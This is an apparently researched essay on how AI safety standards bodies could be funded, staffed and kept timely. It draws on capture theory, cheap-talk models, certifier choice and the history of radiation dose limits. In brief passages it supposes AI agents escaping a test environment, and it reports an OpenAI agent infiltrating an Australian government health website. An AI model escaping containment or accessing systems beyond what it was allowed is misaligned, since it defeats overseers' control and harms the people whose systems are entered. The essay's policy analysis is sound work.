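# Designing independent standards bodies for AI safety recommendations

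## What an independent standards body does, and what keeping pace means

A standards body is an organisation that writes agreed technical requirements or recommendations for others to follow. Some deal with compatibility, such as the gauge of railway track, and others advise on safety, such as how much radiation a worker may receive in a year. Their recommendations are not binding until a government, company, insurer or court adopts them.

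In 2026 governments and frontier developers (companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time) began deciding who should write safety recommendations for AI, who should pay for the work and how often to revise them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July, and OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and intend to do so without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

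Governments are also acting, but in different ways. Australia plans binding requirements. A White House task force has 120 days to develop recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies have pledged to develop and follow common technical standards. However, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, and that nobody has yet explained how enforcement would work.

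### Four jobs

The phrase "standards body" covers organisations that do quite different work, and proposals for AI often run the work together.

Assessing the science means gathering the evidence on a hazard and stating how likely and how serious the harm is. Recommending also requires a judgement, which evidence alone cannot settle, about how much risk people should accept and who should pay to reduce it. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark for bias in AI models, whose designer has to decide, openly or not, how much risk of discrimination to tolerate. One of the 50 experts on AI standards interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi) pointed out that a standard built on an American test of fair selection would be illegal to deploy in Britain.

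Unlike giving advice, making binding rules requires authority, which a legislature or public regulator usually holds. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, usually under a public regulator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly modelled their planned standards authority on one such organisation, the US brokers' regulator FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

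The last job is testing or auditing, which means checking whether a particular company or product meets a requirement. In AI this job overlaps with assessment, because pre-release evaluation (testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the developer offers it to users) can serve either purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, describes its mission as building an empirical understanding of frontier AI safety, and it has concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available. It uses tests for assessment, but the same tests would become audits if someone set a pass mark for them.

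In radiation protection, different bodies do mostly separate jobs. A United Nations committee reviews the science, an independent commission recommends dose limits, and national regulators write the law and inspect. Under Australia's similar plan, described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce the obligations and the country's AI safety institute would supply technical expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute keeps to an advisory role. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not want to mandate them.

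The companies' plan combines more functions. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's account of The Information's reporting, lists support for third-party tests, rules for reporting incidents and a scheme for qualifying auditors; the planners had not settled whether the body should also run tests itself. Combining these functions can help because auditors are often the first to see where a standard fails and can tell the people who wrote it. But a body that audits against its own standard has a reason to avoid announcing that the standard was too weak.

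### How voluntary recommendations acquire force

Some standards spread on their own because adopters benefit from compatibility. Railways, for example, have a selfish reason to agree on a track gauge, since a railway with a different gauge cannot exchange trains with its neighbours. Companies mostly lack such a reason to adopt safety standards, because the harm often falls on someone other than the company that would pay to prevent it. This distinction is central to Roberts and Ziosi's argument about AI. They argue that models from different companies rarely need to work together, so companies need some outside incentive to adopt safety standards. Their interviewees reported low uptake of existing international AI standards.

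Law is the most direct incentive. A legislature can cite a standard in a statute, which makes a voluntary standard mandatory. The EU's AI Act uses a softer approach, called a presumption of conformity. European standards organisations are writing detailed standards under the Act, and a company can show that it complies by following them. A company that takes another route has to demonstrate compliance itself. Trade law adds some pressure between countries. A World Trade Organization agreement encourages governments to base technical rules on international standards, although Roberts and Ziosi note that its exceptions are broad enough for countries to diverge in practice.

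Large customers can enforce a standard through contracts by refusing to deal with suppliers who lack a certificate. In industries with a few dominant buyers, this changes behaviour far up the supply chain. The approach is harder to apply to AI because customers for a general-purpose model are spread across the economy, so few have that leverage over a frontier developer. Models also change constantly, so a certificate for one version may mean little soon after an auditor issues it. For that reason, some interviewees preferred certifying the company's procedures.

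Insurers can do something similar by making a recommendation a condition of cover, or by charging more to firms that ignore it. This works only if firms need the insurance and the insurer can tell who is complying.

Mueller and Yoo explain that a firm accused in a United States court of negligence or defective design after an injury may offer its adherence to a widely accepted standard as evidence that it behaved reasonably, though this evidence does not decide the case. By the same logic, a claimant could point to a standard that the firm disregarded. Firms that publicly claim adherence also risk action by the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers.

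Companies may also adopt a voluntary standard to keep a legislature from imposing a mandatory one. Mueller and Yoo, who argue for private standards, cite empirical support for this from a study of corporate environmental behaviour published in 2000. The threat of legislation has to be credible, so this motive is probably much weaker where a government has made clear that it will not legislate.

Each of these routes makes a recommendation's wording matter more. Once a law cites a recommendation, companies gain more by influencing the text, and any mistake in it affects everyone the law covers. Mueller and Yoo warn that firms must then follow the mandated specification until the regulator updates it, even if engineers have long since found something better.

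### Four features to look for

A standards body is *independent* if it can reach and publish conclusions that funders, members' employers or governments dislike without losing money, members or access. A statement of independence in its founding charter is weak evidence of this. Better evidence is who can dismiss its members, cut its budget or hold back its publications. For AI, it also matters who can withdraw access, since a tester who needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model can lose it.

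In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the US administration planned to move three senior officials out of the Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models and have them report to two White House officials. The reported reason was poor coordination with the department. The account shows that the administration can change who supervises the people running the evaluations, though nothing in it suggests that anyone altered a test result.

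*Funding* can come from voluntary gifts, membership fees, sales, an endowment, a public budget or a levy (a compulsory fee set by law or formula). A body's independence depends on who can stop next year's money after an unwelcome finding. Companies can withhold annual donations in protest but not a levy, so two bodies funded by industry can differ greatly in independence. The source of income can also affect who can read the results. Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, earn royalties from their standards and keep most of them behind a paywall.

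*Membership* covers who nominates the members, how long they serve and what rules govern conflicts of interest, meaning financial or career ties that could sway a member's judgement. These rules are usually easy to find, but members' actual influence is harder to see. ISO and the IEC give each country one vote, yet some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described large technology companies placing experts on several national committees at once. Another interviewee contrasted people who work on standards for 80 hours a week, on a technology company's salary, with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. A body can satisfy every formal rule of balance while a few well-staffed companies do most of the drafting. This is one way a public-interest body can be captured, meaning steered toward the interests of those it oversees. Outsiders often cannot check whether this has happened,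 because many standards organisations publish little about who proposed or wrote a text.

The *review cycle* is the interval at which a body reopens its recommendations. A body may do this on a fixed schedule, after a trigger such as a serious accident, or continuously, and combinations are common. ISO and IEC committees typically revise a standard every five years, according to Fort, but can start earlier. Because a committee may not use that option, the dates of its past revisions are better evidence of how often it revises than the rule is.

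### Keeping pace as a chain of delays

Keeping up with real harms involves a series of separate delays, and different people control different ones. The table shows these delays in an invented case, in which AI agents escape from a test environment through a flaw that other developers also have, and an expert panel advises on how to isolate such agents.

| Link | Who mostly controls it | Invented case |
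| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm occurs | The developer | January, year 1 |
| Detection | Whoever notices and reports it | February, year 1 |
| Assessment | The panel | March, year 1 |
| Changed recommendation | The panel | April, year 1 |
| Adoption | The government | October, year 2 |
| Compliance | The companies | April, year 3 |

Lag here means the time from usable evidence of a harm to a changed recommendation. The panel's lag of two months would be excellent, but the public still waits 27 months for protection, mainly because the law cites the old edition of the recommendation and the government takes a year and a half to replace it. Protection can be just as slow if new recommendations bind companies automatically but the panel meets only once every five years.

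Anyone who complains that a standards body is slow should therefore specify which link is slow. Detection often depends on companies that have little wish to publicise their failures. After an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, the government called the company's disclosure inadequate, and its review recommended considering mandatory reporting with deadlines. Changing a standards body's review cycle would not have fixed the inadequate disclosure. The Australian plan would also affect adoption by requiring companies to respond to updated standards as the technology changes, although Piper Alderman stress that much depends on provisions that have not yet been drafted.

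The AI Security Institute reports that risks now emerge earlier, during a model's development. A standards body that begins looking when a product goes on sale would miss these risks.

### A fast body can be wrong

Short delays are useful only if the advice is sound. A hasty recommendation may respond to a false alarm, or identify a real harm but prescribe a remedy that does nothing. In the 1990s the US government tried to standardise an encryption system that would let law enforcement read protected communications. Matt Blaze, a researcher, published major security flaws in it, hardly anyone adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. The episode shows that an official specification can be technically unsound, and that voluntary adoption and outside scrutiny can limit the damage, though it is not evidence that haste caused the flaws.

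The usual safeguards against error take time. ISO standards take between 18 and 36 months to develop. ISO and the IEC have faster procedures, one of which lets an outside organisation write a specification and submit it for approval. But Roberts and Ziosi warn that lighter scrutiny makes corporate capture easier, and that even these procedures are slow compared with AI development. Wider participation can also cause delays. Their interviewees described newcomers joining late and reopening questions on which the committee had nearly agreed.

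Fort sees a similar tension in how countries might be grouped. She rates a small group of like-minded governments high on responsiveness and low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive group the reverse. These ratings are her judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible.

Roberts and Ziosi propose that established bodies standardise mature matters such as management procedures, while quicker institutions write the detailed specifications for testing new models. Their evidence comes from a case study of fairness in language models, which they do not present as representative. The quicker institutions would bear most of the risk of error and capture, which makes their independence more important.

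Speed therefore needs to be measured alongside other things, such as how often a body withdrew its advice and whether later evidence supported the direction of its changes. Reversals need careful interpretation, because a body that corrects itself promptly may be doing better than one that never admits a mistake.

### What kinds of evidence exist

The evidence on these features is indirect, because nobody can assign funding rules to standards bodies at random and wait thirty years for the outcome. Theory can show the direction and mechanism of a rule's effect on members or funders, but not its size. Radiation protection has more than a century of dated evidence and dated limits, enough to measure actual lags, though only for a single hazard whose worst effects can take decades to appear. Bodies that oversee brokers, nuclear operators or vaccines offer more variety of design, but their industries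 also differ in many other ways. Statistical studies can estimate how far conclusions shift with the source of money, usually for individual researchers or panels and seldom for whole institutions. The AI bodies now operating are the closest match and have the shortest record. The frontier AI designs of 2026 have no record, but their documents can show who would hold the power to dismiss, defund or silence, which is worth knowing before anyone signs them.

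## What theory predicts about funding, membership and consensus

Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have built models of how industries, governments and experts influence public decisions. Some apply to who pays for a standards body, others to who sits on it or how many members must agree. They do not all support the same design, and a rule that solves one problem can make another worse.

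### Concentrated gains, scattered losses

Suppose a weak safety rule saves three companies 100 million dollars each and costs 300 million people two dollars each. The public loses 600 million dollars, twice what the companies gain. Yet each company has good reason to spend millions to get the rule, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon opposing it to save two dollars. The companies can also organise easily because there are only three of them.

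The economist George Stigler (1971) based his theory of regulation on the ability of relatively small groups to obtain rules that suit them. He concluded that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Applied to standards bodies, his argument predicts that a body will reach softer conclusions if its funders can stop paying.

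Capture could also keep an old rule in place. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the workplace limit on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed they had come to value the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. If he was right, the companies that meet a standard first may later oppose revising it.

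Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that inferences like this one go beyond the evidence. A rule may stay unchanged because the public likes it, because of inertia, or because American political institutions make any change difficult. They trace this kind of inference to Stigler, who held that researchers should deduce a policy's purpose from its effects. Since every regulation redistributes money, researchers who look for winners will find some.

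Their stricter test has three parts. Someone alleging capture should:

- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railroads. Olney wrote that the older the new Interstate Commerce Commission became, the more it would see things the railroads' way. The letter records only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

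Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Proof of some industry influence over an industry-funded standards body would therefore not show that the public would be better off without the body.

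Their test will miss real cases, as they accept. Wallach, reviewing the book, called the definition exceptionally demanding and noted their admission that probably no case satisfies it without controversy. The closest case they found was the US airline regulator of the early 1970s. Stigler's theory has the opposite weakness, because it makes capture look nearly inevitable, while the book's contributors found real limits on industry influence at agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation.

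### Why a government might tie its own hands

Governments can also want a convenient answer. A minister may sincerely favour strict limits on dangerous AI models and still want an exception later, when a domestic company is about to miss a launch date. Companies know this, and if they expect an exception, they will delay spending on compliance. The limit will then achieve little, even if the minister still supports it.

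A government can make a policy promise believable by giving the decision to a body it cannot easily overrule. An independent central bank, for example, keeps interest rates away from politicians who might cut them before an election. By the same reasoning, a standards body should have members with fixed terms, restrictions on dismissing them, and a budget that runs past the next election. If the reasoning is right, bodies with these protections will revise their recommendations less when governments change, and companies will start complying earlier.

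A purely advisory body offers a weaker commitment, because the government can ignore its advice. The strength of the commitment then depends largely on how embarrassing it would be to do so. If the body publishes its recommendations and ministers must publicly explain any departure from them, the advice puts some pressure on the government even without legal force.

The main objection is that voters cannot easily correct a protected body that gets things wrong. Mueller and Yoo observe that mechanisms for democratic accountability often reduce speed and responsiveness, so a body that answers to fewer people may well act faster, but its protection also keeps it in place if it acts badly. Independence from ministers also does not make a body independent of companies. Olney expected the railroad commission to drift toward the railroads simply as it aged.

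Commitment works by making decisions hard to reverse, but when evidence changes quickly, a safety recommendation sometimes needs reversing within weeks. A government could address this by protecting the members and the goal while letting the members change the specific requirements. The central bank analogy is imperfect here, because an inflation target is much easier to state than an acceptable level of risk from AI.

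### How much a biased expert can tell a panel

Even a well-protected panel needs information, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much an expert with a stake in a decision can tell a decision-maker who knows about the stake. If the expert can say anything without direct penalty and nobody can check it, the expert will in effect report only which interval the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) later found and repaired mistakes in the proof, and the result stands.

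Suppose, for example, that the possible safety rules lie on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (loosest), and that the panel initially considers every point equally likely to be right. The panel's loss grows with the square of the distance between the rule it chooses and the right one. A company engineer knows which rule is right but would prefer one that is looser by 1/20 of the scale.

If the panel took the engineer's number at face value, the engineer would add 1/20. A panel that expected this would subtract 1/20, so the engineer would add more. The panel therefore cannot trust an exact number, but a vague report can still be credible, because switching from "strict" to "medium" might move the rule further than the engineer wants.

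*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the same case to test the honesty of language models, gives the formulas. Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, *b*. With *N* intervals, the shortest has length (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1))/*N*, which must be positive. When *b* = 1/20, at most three intervals fit. Their lengths are 2/15, 1/3 and 8/15, so the engineer can credibly report whether the right answer lies below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47.

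The panel responds by choosing the middle of the reported interval: 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An engineer who knows that the right answer is exactly on the first boundary, at 0.13, would like the rule to be 0.18. That is halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so the engineer gains nothing by reporting one of the two adjacent intervals rather than the other. The same is true at the other boundary.

The intervals are unequal because a statement against the company's interest is more credible. The engineer can therefore be fairly precise when conceding that a rule must be strict. An assurance that a loose rule is safe covers more than half the scale, so the panel learns much less from it.

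The information an expert can convey falls quickly as the expert's bias grows. The thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) imply that an expert can send four distinguishable reports only if the bias is below 1/24, three only if it is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. An expert with a bias of 1/4 or more can convey nothing. The table compares biased experts with neutral outsiders who know less. "Typical error" is the square root of the average squared error, as a fraction of the scale.

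| Who advises | Distinguishable reports | Typical error if the panel decides | Typical error if the adviser decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider, bias 1/100 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Insider, bias 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Insider, bias 1/10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Insider, bias 1/4 | 1 (no information) | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Neutral outsider who knows the right third of the scale | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
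| Neutral outsider who knows the right half | 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

An insider with a bias of 1/20 is thus slightly more useful to the panel than a neutral outsider who can place the answer only in the correct half, but less useful than one who can place it in the correct third. Excluding insiders makes sense if reasonably knowledgeable outsiders exist, but it can do more harm than good in a field where outsiders know almost nothing.

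The last column provides a serious argument for self-regulation. If the panel let the mildly biased engineer write the rule, the error would fall from 0.13 to 0.05, because the engineer would use everything he or she knew. But the rule would always be too loose, and the calculation treats a rule that is slightly too loose as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount. That is hard to accept when a loose rule could lead to deaths. A company's bias is also unlikely to be as small as 1/20 if most of the harm falls on outsiders.

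The model also assumes that the panel knows how large the bias is. In practice, the panel has to rely on members' declared interests, which is a reason to require detailed declarations even from experts nobody intends to exclude.

The predictions change most when a panel can check what experts tell it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a rival line of theory in which experts can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say. A panel that receives a developer's raw test results and logs is closer to that situation than one that hears only the developer's opinion. Even so, Pei (2015) found in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* that an expert who must spend resources to get information will study the problem in less detail rather than learn everything and withhold some of it, which would leave the panel with no withheld information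 to demand.

Giving the panel its own sources of information is usually a sensible remedy for biased advice, but *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) showed that a biased expert may reveal less to a decision-maker who has private information. Hiring independent scientists may therefore increase what the panel knows by less than the information those scientists provide.

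### Choosing a certifier

The discussion so far has been about a single panel. If several bodies can certify a product, the company can choose among them, as bond issuers choose the agencies that rate their debt.

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analysed how a product's sponsor chooses a certifier. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more users. The sponsor therefore looks for the most lenient certifier whose approval will still convince users to adopt the product.

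In a hypothetical example, a developer's customers believe that its model has a 60% chance of being safe and will buy only if they are at least 80% sure. Three auditors all approve every safe model, but the lenient one also approves half of the unsafe models, the moderate one a quarter and the strict one none. Approval from the lenient auditor would raise customers' confidence to only 75%, which is too low, while approval from the moderate one would raise it to 86%. The developer chooses the moderate auditor over the strict one because that raises its chance of approval from 60% to 70%.

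A better-regarded developer, whose model customers already think is 70% likely to be safe, can use the lenient auditor, because approval there raises customers' confidence to 82%. Lerner and Tirole conclude more generally that developers with more attractive offerings choose more lenient certifiers and concede less to users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) later tested this against the rules of real standards organisations and found that more lenient bodies demanded fewer concessions and that the standards taken to them were of higher quality. Approval from a lenient certifier is therefore weak evidence either way about a model's safety.

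When several AI auditors or standards bodies compete for developers' business, the theory predicts that strictness will settle near the lowest level that customers accept. That level might be quite high for risks to the customer, such as a model that leaks the customer's data, but it will probably be much lower for risks to strangers, such as a model that helps someone with a weapon. In the example, customers who needed only 70% confidence would let even the first developer use the lenient auditor.

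This gap also limits how far Lerner and Tirole's conclusions about government apply. They found that regulation cannot improve on private choices when standards are mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when they are attractive. But their model covers sponsors, certifiers and users, and does not separately include bystanders who suffer the harm. Where bystanders bear the risk, the case for letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor is stronger than their results suggest. In *Certifying New Technologies*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) found that a standards organisation is an effective certifier only if it puts enough weight on users' interests. A body protecting the public would need to give similar weight to the interests of people who never buy the product.

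*The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) challenges the prediction of leniency with a model in which the company can change its price after the result. The company can charge more after passing a very tough test or cut its price after failing a soft one, so it picks either the toughest test available or the softest. It picks the toughest when buyers start out sceptical and have little information of their own, as they might with a new kind of product.

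That could describe some buyers of frontier models, so competition between auditors might sometimes push strictness upward. But the result depends on every test being public and on there being only one seller. If a developer can hide a failed audit, it can try a strict auditor first and then go to a more lenient one if it fails. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, identified conditions under which sellers do this with demanding certifiers that keep rejections secret. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they begin would prevent this.

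### Consensus as a waiting game

Many standards committees avoid simple majority votes. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest on a substantial issue. Two-thirds of its participating members can approve a draft, provided the committee has made every attempt to resolve objections. OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, has required two-thirds approval with no more than a quarter objecting.

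*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models what happens when each side can block a decision and neither can pay the other to give in. Two companies each propose a standard, and each knows only the quality of its own proposal. If a proposal of quality *q* wins, its sponsor gains *W* × *q* and the rival gains the smaller amount *L* × *q*. Both lose by waiting, and the contest ends when one gives in. Economists call this a war of attrition.

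The sponsor of a weak proposal gives in sooner, since it expects to gain more from adopting its rival's. In the model's symmetric equilibrium the better proposal always wins, so the delay serves to screen out the weaker one. Its length depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, (*W* − *L*)/*L*, the extra gain from winning as a proportion of the loser's gain, and the delay disappears when vested interest is zero.

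Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, both companies discount the future at 10% a year, and the winner gains twice as much as the loser. If the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.5, its sponsor holds out for nearly three years. If it has a quality of 0.8, its sponsor holds out for about ten, even though the other proposal can be at most 0.2 better. Delay is longest when the committee has two good options and would lose little by picking either.

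A neutral member who knows nothing about the proposals' quality could instead end the deadlock by tossing a coin. In this example, the best time to do so is after 14 months. The average outcome, net of losses from delay, is then worth 0.57, compared with 0.53 if the companies fight to the end and 0.50 if the committee tosses a coin on the first day. If the winner gains three times as much as the loser, fighting to the end yields only 0.46, less than an immediate coin toss. A neutral member who understood the proposals would presumably do better than a coin.

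The model implies that several popular remedies for slow committees will disappoint. Meeting more often hardly helps, because the delay comes from companies waiting for each other. A shorter review cycle probably has the same limitation. Starting work before companies have invested in rival approaches reduces vested interest, but the committee then knows less. The internet's designers, for example, fixed the length of its addresses early and failed to anticipate how many the world would need. Simcoe separately found that internet standards committees moved more slowly where signs of vested interest were greater, which fits the model.

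The model attributes patience entirely to the quality of a proposal, which makes the outcome of these contests look more reassuring than it is. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard at all, so waiting may favour the large firms' proposals. They also cite an estimate that taking part costs a medium or large company 50,000 dollars a year for each organisation it joins, and in 2003 Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) forbids any one interest category from holding a majority on a committee, but a consumer group may still lack the money to keep taking part until a dispute is settled.

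A more basic problem is that Farrell and Simcoe assume both companies prefer either standard to none, whereas a company facing an expensive safety requirement may prefer no recommendation at all. That company then has no reason ever to give in, and a consensus rule gives it a veto, so delay in such a committee does not improve quality.

The remedy in that case is to change what happens if the talks fail. Farrell and Simcoe discuss a government agency that must decide by a fixed date but will accept an industry consensus reached before then. This makes stalling much less attractive, provided participants believe the agency will otherwise decide for itself.

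### Predictions that evidence could refute

The arguments conflict most sharply over membership. Keeping company employees off a panel reduces the industry's influence and makes deadlock less likely, but the panel may then know too little to give good advice. None of the models shows which effect is larger in a real institution, but they imply patterns that should appear in the records of existing bodies.

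| Argument | Design feature | Prediction | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capture | Funding | Bodies whose funders can withdraw give softer advice than bodies with secure income | Both kinds give similar advice on the same hazard |
| Capture | Review cycle | Companies that already comply resist revision | They seek stricter revisions as often as outsiders do |
| Commitment | Terms and dismissal | Protected members hold their advice steady when governments change | Their advice shifts with elections as much as other bodies' |
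| Biased experts | Membership | Excluding insiders improves advice only where outsiders know nearly as much | Exclusion improves advice even where outsiders know little |
| Choice of certifier | Who picks the auditor | Lenient auditors gain business when developers choose, especially if strangers bear the risk | Strict auditors gain business for those risks too |
| Consensus | Voting rule | Higher stakes and thresholds lengthen delay, and neutral tie-breakers shorten it | Delay is unrelated to stakes or voting rules |
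| Consensus | Meeting schedule | Meeting more often does little to speed up contested decisions | Contested decisions speed up when only the schedule changes |

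## Radiation dose limits against the evidence of harm, 1895 to today

X-rays injured people within months of their discovery in 1895, and experts have been publishing advice about them ever since.

A dose limit is the highest radiation dose a person may receive from regulated sources in a set period. Scientists now state it in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for both the energy the body absorbs and how harmful that type of radiation is. People receive an average of two or three mSv a year from natural sources, which the limits mostly exclude. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends the limits, began in 1928 as a committee of a medical congress.

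The table shows how the dose limit for workers has changed. One rem equals 10 mSv. The roentgen is an older unit, and one roentgen of X-rays gives soft tissue a dose of roughly 10 mSv, so the early conversions are approximate.

| Year | Source of the limit | Limit for workers | Approximate mSv a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1925 | Mutscheller's proposal | 1/100 of the dose that reddens skin, every 30 days | 600 |
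| 1934 | International committee | 0.2 roentgens a day | 500 to 600 |
| 1934 or 1936 | US committee | 0.1 roentgens a day | 250 to 300 |
| 1948 | US committee | 0.3 roentgens a week | 150 |
| 1958 | ICRP | 5 rem a year, averaged from age 18 | 50 |
| 1977 | ICRP | 50 mSv in any year | 50 |
| 1990 | ICRP | 100 mSv in five years, with no more than 50 in any one | 20 |

### Reddened skin as a measuring instrument

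Doctors around the world were using X-rays within a year of Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery. Reports of burns, hair loss, eye damage and skin cancer followed over the next few decades. In Chicago in 1896, Wolfram Fuchs advised operators to keep exposures as short as possible and the X-ray tube at least 30 cm from the body.

This advice was sensible and easy to follow, but professional bodies were slow to issue their own. According to Malone's *X-rays for medical imaging*, the German Röntgen Society published a one-page warning in 1913 and its British counterpart issued rules in 1915. In 1928 a radiology congress adopted the first international recommendations, which were three and a half pages long and based on a British committee's 1921 report.

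Radiologists spent only part of the 32 years between Fuchs and the congress deliberating. They held no international congress until 1925 and had no agreed unit of dose until the 1928 congress adopted the roentgen. Before then, they often measured dose by its effect on skin. One definition of the unit was the dose that faintly reddened or bronzed the skin in 80% of cases within ten to twenty days. The result depended on the patient's complexion and on how well the observer could distinguish colours.

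Researchers nevertheless derived limits from the skin-reddening dose. A historical presentation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists two from the mid-1920s. Arthur Mutscheller proposed a hundredth of that dose in 30 days, and the Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert proposed a tenth in a year. If reddening takes about 500 roentgens, as a later estimate suggests, Mutscheller's limit comes to 60 roentgens a year and Sievert's to 50.

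The agreement offers little reassurance, because both men had started from the dose that reddens skin and divided it by a round number. Both also assumed a "tolerance dose", a threshold below which radiation does no harm. Reddening appears within weeks, whereas many cancers take decades, so a limit derived from the skin could protect against cancer only by luck.

The international committee recommended its first numerical limit, 0.2 roentgens a day, in 1934. The US committee chose 0.1 roentgens a day. The National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* dates that choice to 1936, although other accounts give 1934. The two committees measured the dose differently, so the gap was smaller than it appears. The wartime project to build the atomic bomb used the US limit.

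Neither figure protected the women who painted watch dials with luminous radium paint. They shaped their brushes to a point with their lips and swallowed radium, which settled in their bones. Doctors were reporting illness and deaths among them in the 1920s, but the US committee did not recommend a limit of 0.1 micrograms of radium in the body until about 1940. That limit has no simple equivalent in the table, because radium in bone irradiates the body for years.

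### Genetics, fallout and the cuts of the 1950s

After the war, reactors and new radioactive materials exposed many more people. In June 1948 a subcommittee of the US National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP) decided to halve the daily limit and restate it as 0.3 roentgens a week. NCRP's *Permissible Dose from External Sources* records that the change was meant to protect the blood-forming organs. NCRP did not formally publish the new limit until 1954, four years after the international commission lowered its own.

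Geneticists wanted still lower limits. The American geneticist Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and nobody had found a dose too small to have this effect. At a 1952 conference in Stockholm, British members of the commission suggested limiting the average person to 3 roentgens over 30 years, about 30 mSv. They thought that dose might raise the natural mutation rate by 10%, and that the limit would cause no serious practical or economic difficulty. Sievert, who wanted 5 roentgens, objected that 3 would be too strict for Sweden, where builders used concrete containing radioactive shale.

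Muller proposed a permissible dose of his own and later conceded that it was rather high. He said he had feared that a lower dose would antagonise people who worked with radiation, and that they would go on ignoring genetic damage. Evidently, experts without a financial interest can also adjust their advice to influence its audience.

Fallout from nuclear weapons tests then turned a specialist dispute into a public one. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council published major reviews of the hazard, and by 1958 the commission had cut the limit for workers to an average of 50 mSv a year. The commission probably had institutional reasons for the cut as well as scientific ones. Other institutions were threatening to take over its work and that of its American counterpart, which gave both an incentive to show that they could act.

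The 1958 limit capped a worker's accumulated dose at 5 × (*N* − 18) rem, where *N* was the worker's age. A 30-year-old could have received up to 60 rem (600 mSv). Someone with a low past dose could exceed 50 mSv in a single year, subject to a separate maximum for each quarter.

In 1977 the ICRP abandoned the formula and applied the 50 mSv limit to every year. The Japanese edition of its *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977) notes that the number had stayed the same but its meaning had changed greatly. The European Commission (1978) proposed the same change in European law. It also proposed dropping the general population's separate limit of 5 rem per head over 30 years, the figure Sievert had preferred in 1952.

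### How doses can fall while the limit stays the same

The modern system combines a theory about low doses with a rule for reducing exposure. Under the linear no-threshold model, the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small, so halving a dose halves the extra risk and no dose is entirely safe.

The model is partly an assumption. ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) acknowledged that there was little direct evidence of harm at or below the annual limits. Most of the data came from higher doses, often received quickly. Small effects are also hard to detect. By the commission's 1990 estimates, 100 mSv adds about 0.4 percentage points to a worker's chance of dying of cancer, which already kills about a fifth to a quarter of people in rich countries. A study would need an enormous number of people to distinguish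 that increase from chance.

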